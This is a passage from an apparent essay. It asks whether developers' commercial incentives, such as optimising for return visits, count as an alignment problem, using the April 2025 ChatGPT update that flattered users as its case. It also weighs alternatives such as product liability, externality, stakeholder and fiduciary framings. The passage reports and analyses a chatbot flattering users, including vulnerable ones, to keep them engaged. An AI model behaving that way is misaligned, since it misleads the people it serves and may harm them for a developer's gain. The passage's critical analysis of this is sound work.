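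A public library offering a free chatbot might also have trained it on thumbs-up data and ended up with one that flatters users. To isolate the effect of commercial incentives, researchers would have to compare developers that earn their money in different ways. These incentives may also affect decisions without anyone intending harm. A company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to count return visits, but may not measure flattery until much later. Its staff can then make honest decisions based on the data they have and still favor the business. I think this plausibly explains what happened in April 2025, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

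OpenAI is in the position of Mark, the man with the recommendation system. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so if OpenAI meant them, the update was a failure of direct alignment. If executives privately cared more about return visits, the model was doing what OpenAI wanted and the failure was social. The four-party account instead classifies the case by who gained. If OpenAI gained overall, the model favored the developer over its users, but if the harm from bad publicity outweighed the benefit of the extra visits, the model may have harmed users for nobody's benefit.

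The people at greatest risk were ChatGPT's own users, who had accepted OpenAI's terms. The case is therefore weaker evidence that developers' incentives endanger people who never use AI.

### What the word is good for

The best reason to call developers' incentives an alignment problem is that doing so keeps people from assuming that a model that pleases its operator is good for everyone. If a company deliberately chose return visits as its goal and trained a model like the April one, it could truthfully call the model aligned by Christiano's definition. Anyone who has learned to ask "aligned with whom?" would not be reassured. Using the label also helps researchers remember that the value of a better training method depends on the goals it serves. If they find a way to make chatbots pursue any goal faithfully, a company can use it to build a chatbot that flatters users more reliably.

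Critics of the label can point out that a company has legitimate aims of its own. OpenAI may want to make money, overtake Google and hire the best mathematicians. The public doesn't share these goals, but it generally accepts that a company may have them. Korinek and Balwit consider the freedom to design products and compete valuable in itself in open societies. Private ambitions are therefore normal in a company, though they would be a malfunction in an AI system.

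The public also didn't design these companies. LaCroix notes that an AI system has no inherent values, so its objectives come from the people who program it. A company consists of people who bring their own values, and Sam Altman's goals, for example, aren't the result of a programming error. Korinek and Balwit weaken this contrast by noting that parents and military leaders also try to instill goals in people. A defender of the label could add that legislatures designed the corporate form, as David Ciepley's franchise theory emphasizes, but legislatures let founders choose a company's purpose.

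Critics may worry most that the word "alignment" turns a political conflict into a technical one. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes to align AI with society by designing the right rules. In its example, two AI agents each want as much cake as possible, while a human wants them to share it equally. Whoever cuts the cake chooses last, so even a greedy cutter makes the pieces equal. Similar rules could be useful for regulating companies. But the example starts with one human who has already decided that equal shares are right, and the model doesn't separately represent a developer with a stake in the result. Such rules can't settle people's disagreements about whether a chatbot should keep a lonely man company every evening, or who should profit if it does.

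The objection has less force against LaCroix, who uses the vocabulary of alignment to argue that the problem is mainly one of governance. Calling an AI system misaligned is also less open to the objection when the writer names the people whose goals the system fails to serve. A critic can fairly call a company misaligned with a public goal it has adopted, as OpenAI did in its Charter. Saying that OpenAI is misaligned with its own mission is a charge of inconsistency, and the critic can make it without showing that the company is humanity's agent.

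### Other names for the problem

Critics who see the public as an injured outsider can describe the April update in existing terms, as a defective product where it hurt users and an externality where it hurt their families. Unlike "misalignment", both terms directly raise the question of who should pay.

Under stakeholder theory, OpenAI's fault would be that it neglected people in a fragile state before it changed a product they relied on. An impact assessment might have made it consider them. Public utility regulators would call the fault a breach of service standards. They could require a test for sycophancy before every update without asking what anyone at OpenAI had wanted, much as they might require a water company to test its supply.

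A writer on social license would say that OpenAI had lost credibility. Informal pressure can work quickly here because any user can notice the flattery. But it depends on people objecting, and the people the model affected most may also have enjoyed it most.

Under agency theory, the update would be disloyal, like a financial adviser praising a client's worst ideas to keep the account. That charge is hard to make on behalf of the public at large, because it requires showing that OpenAI was acting for them. It is easier to make on behalf of users, using Jack Balkin's concept of information fiduciaries, since OpenAI acknowledged after the update that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.
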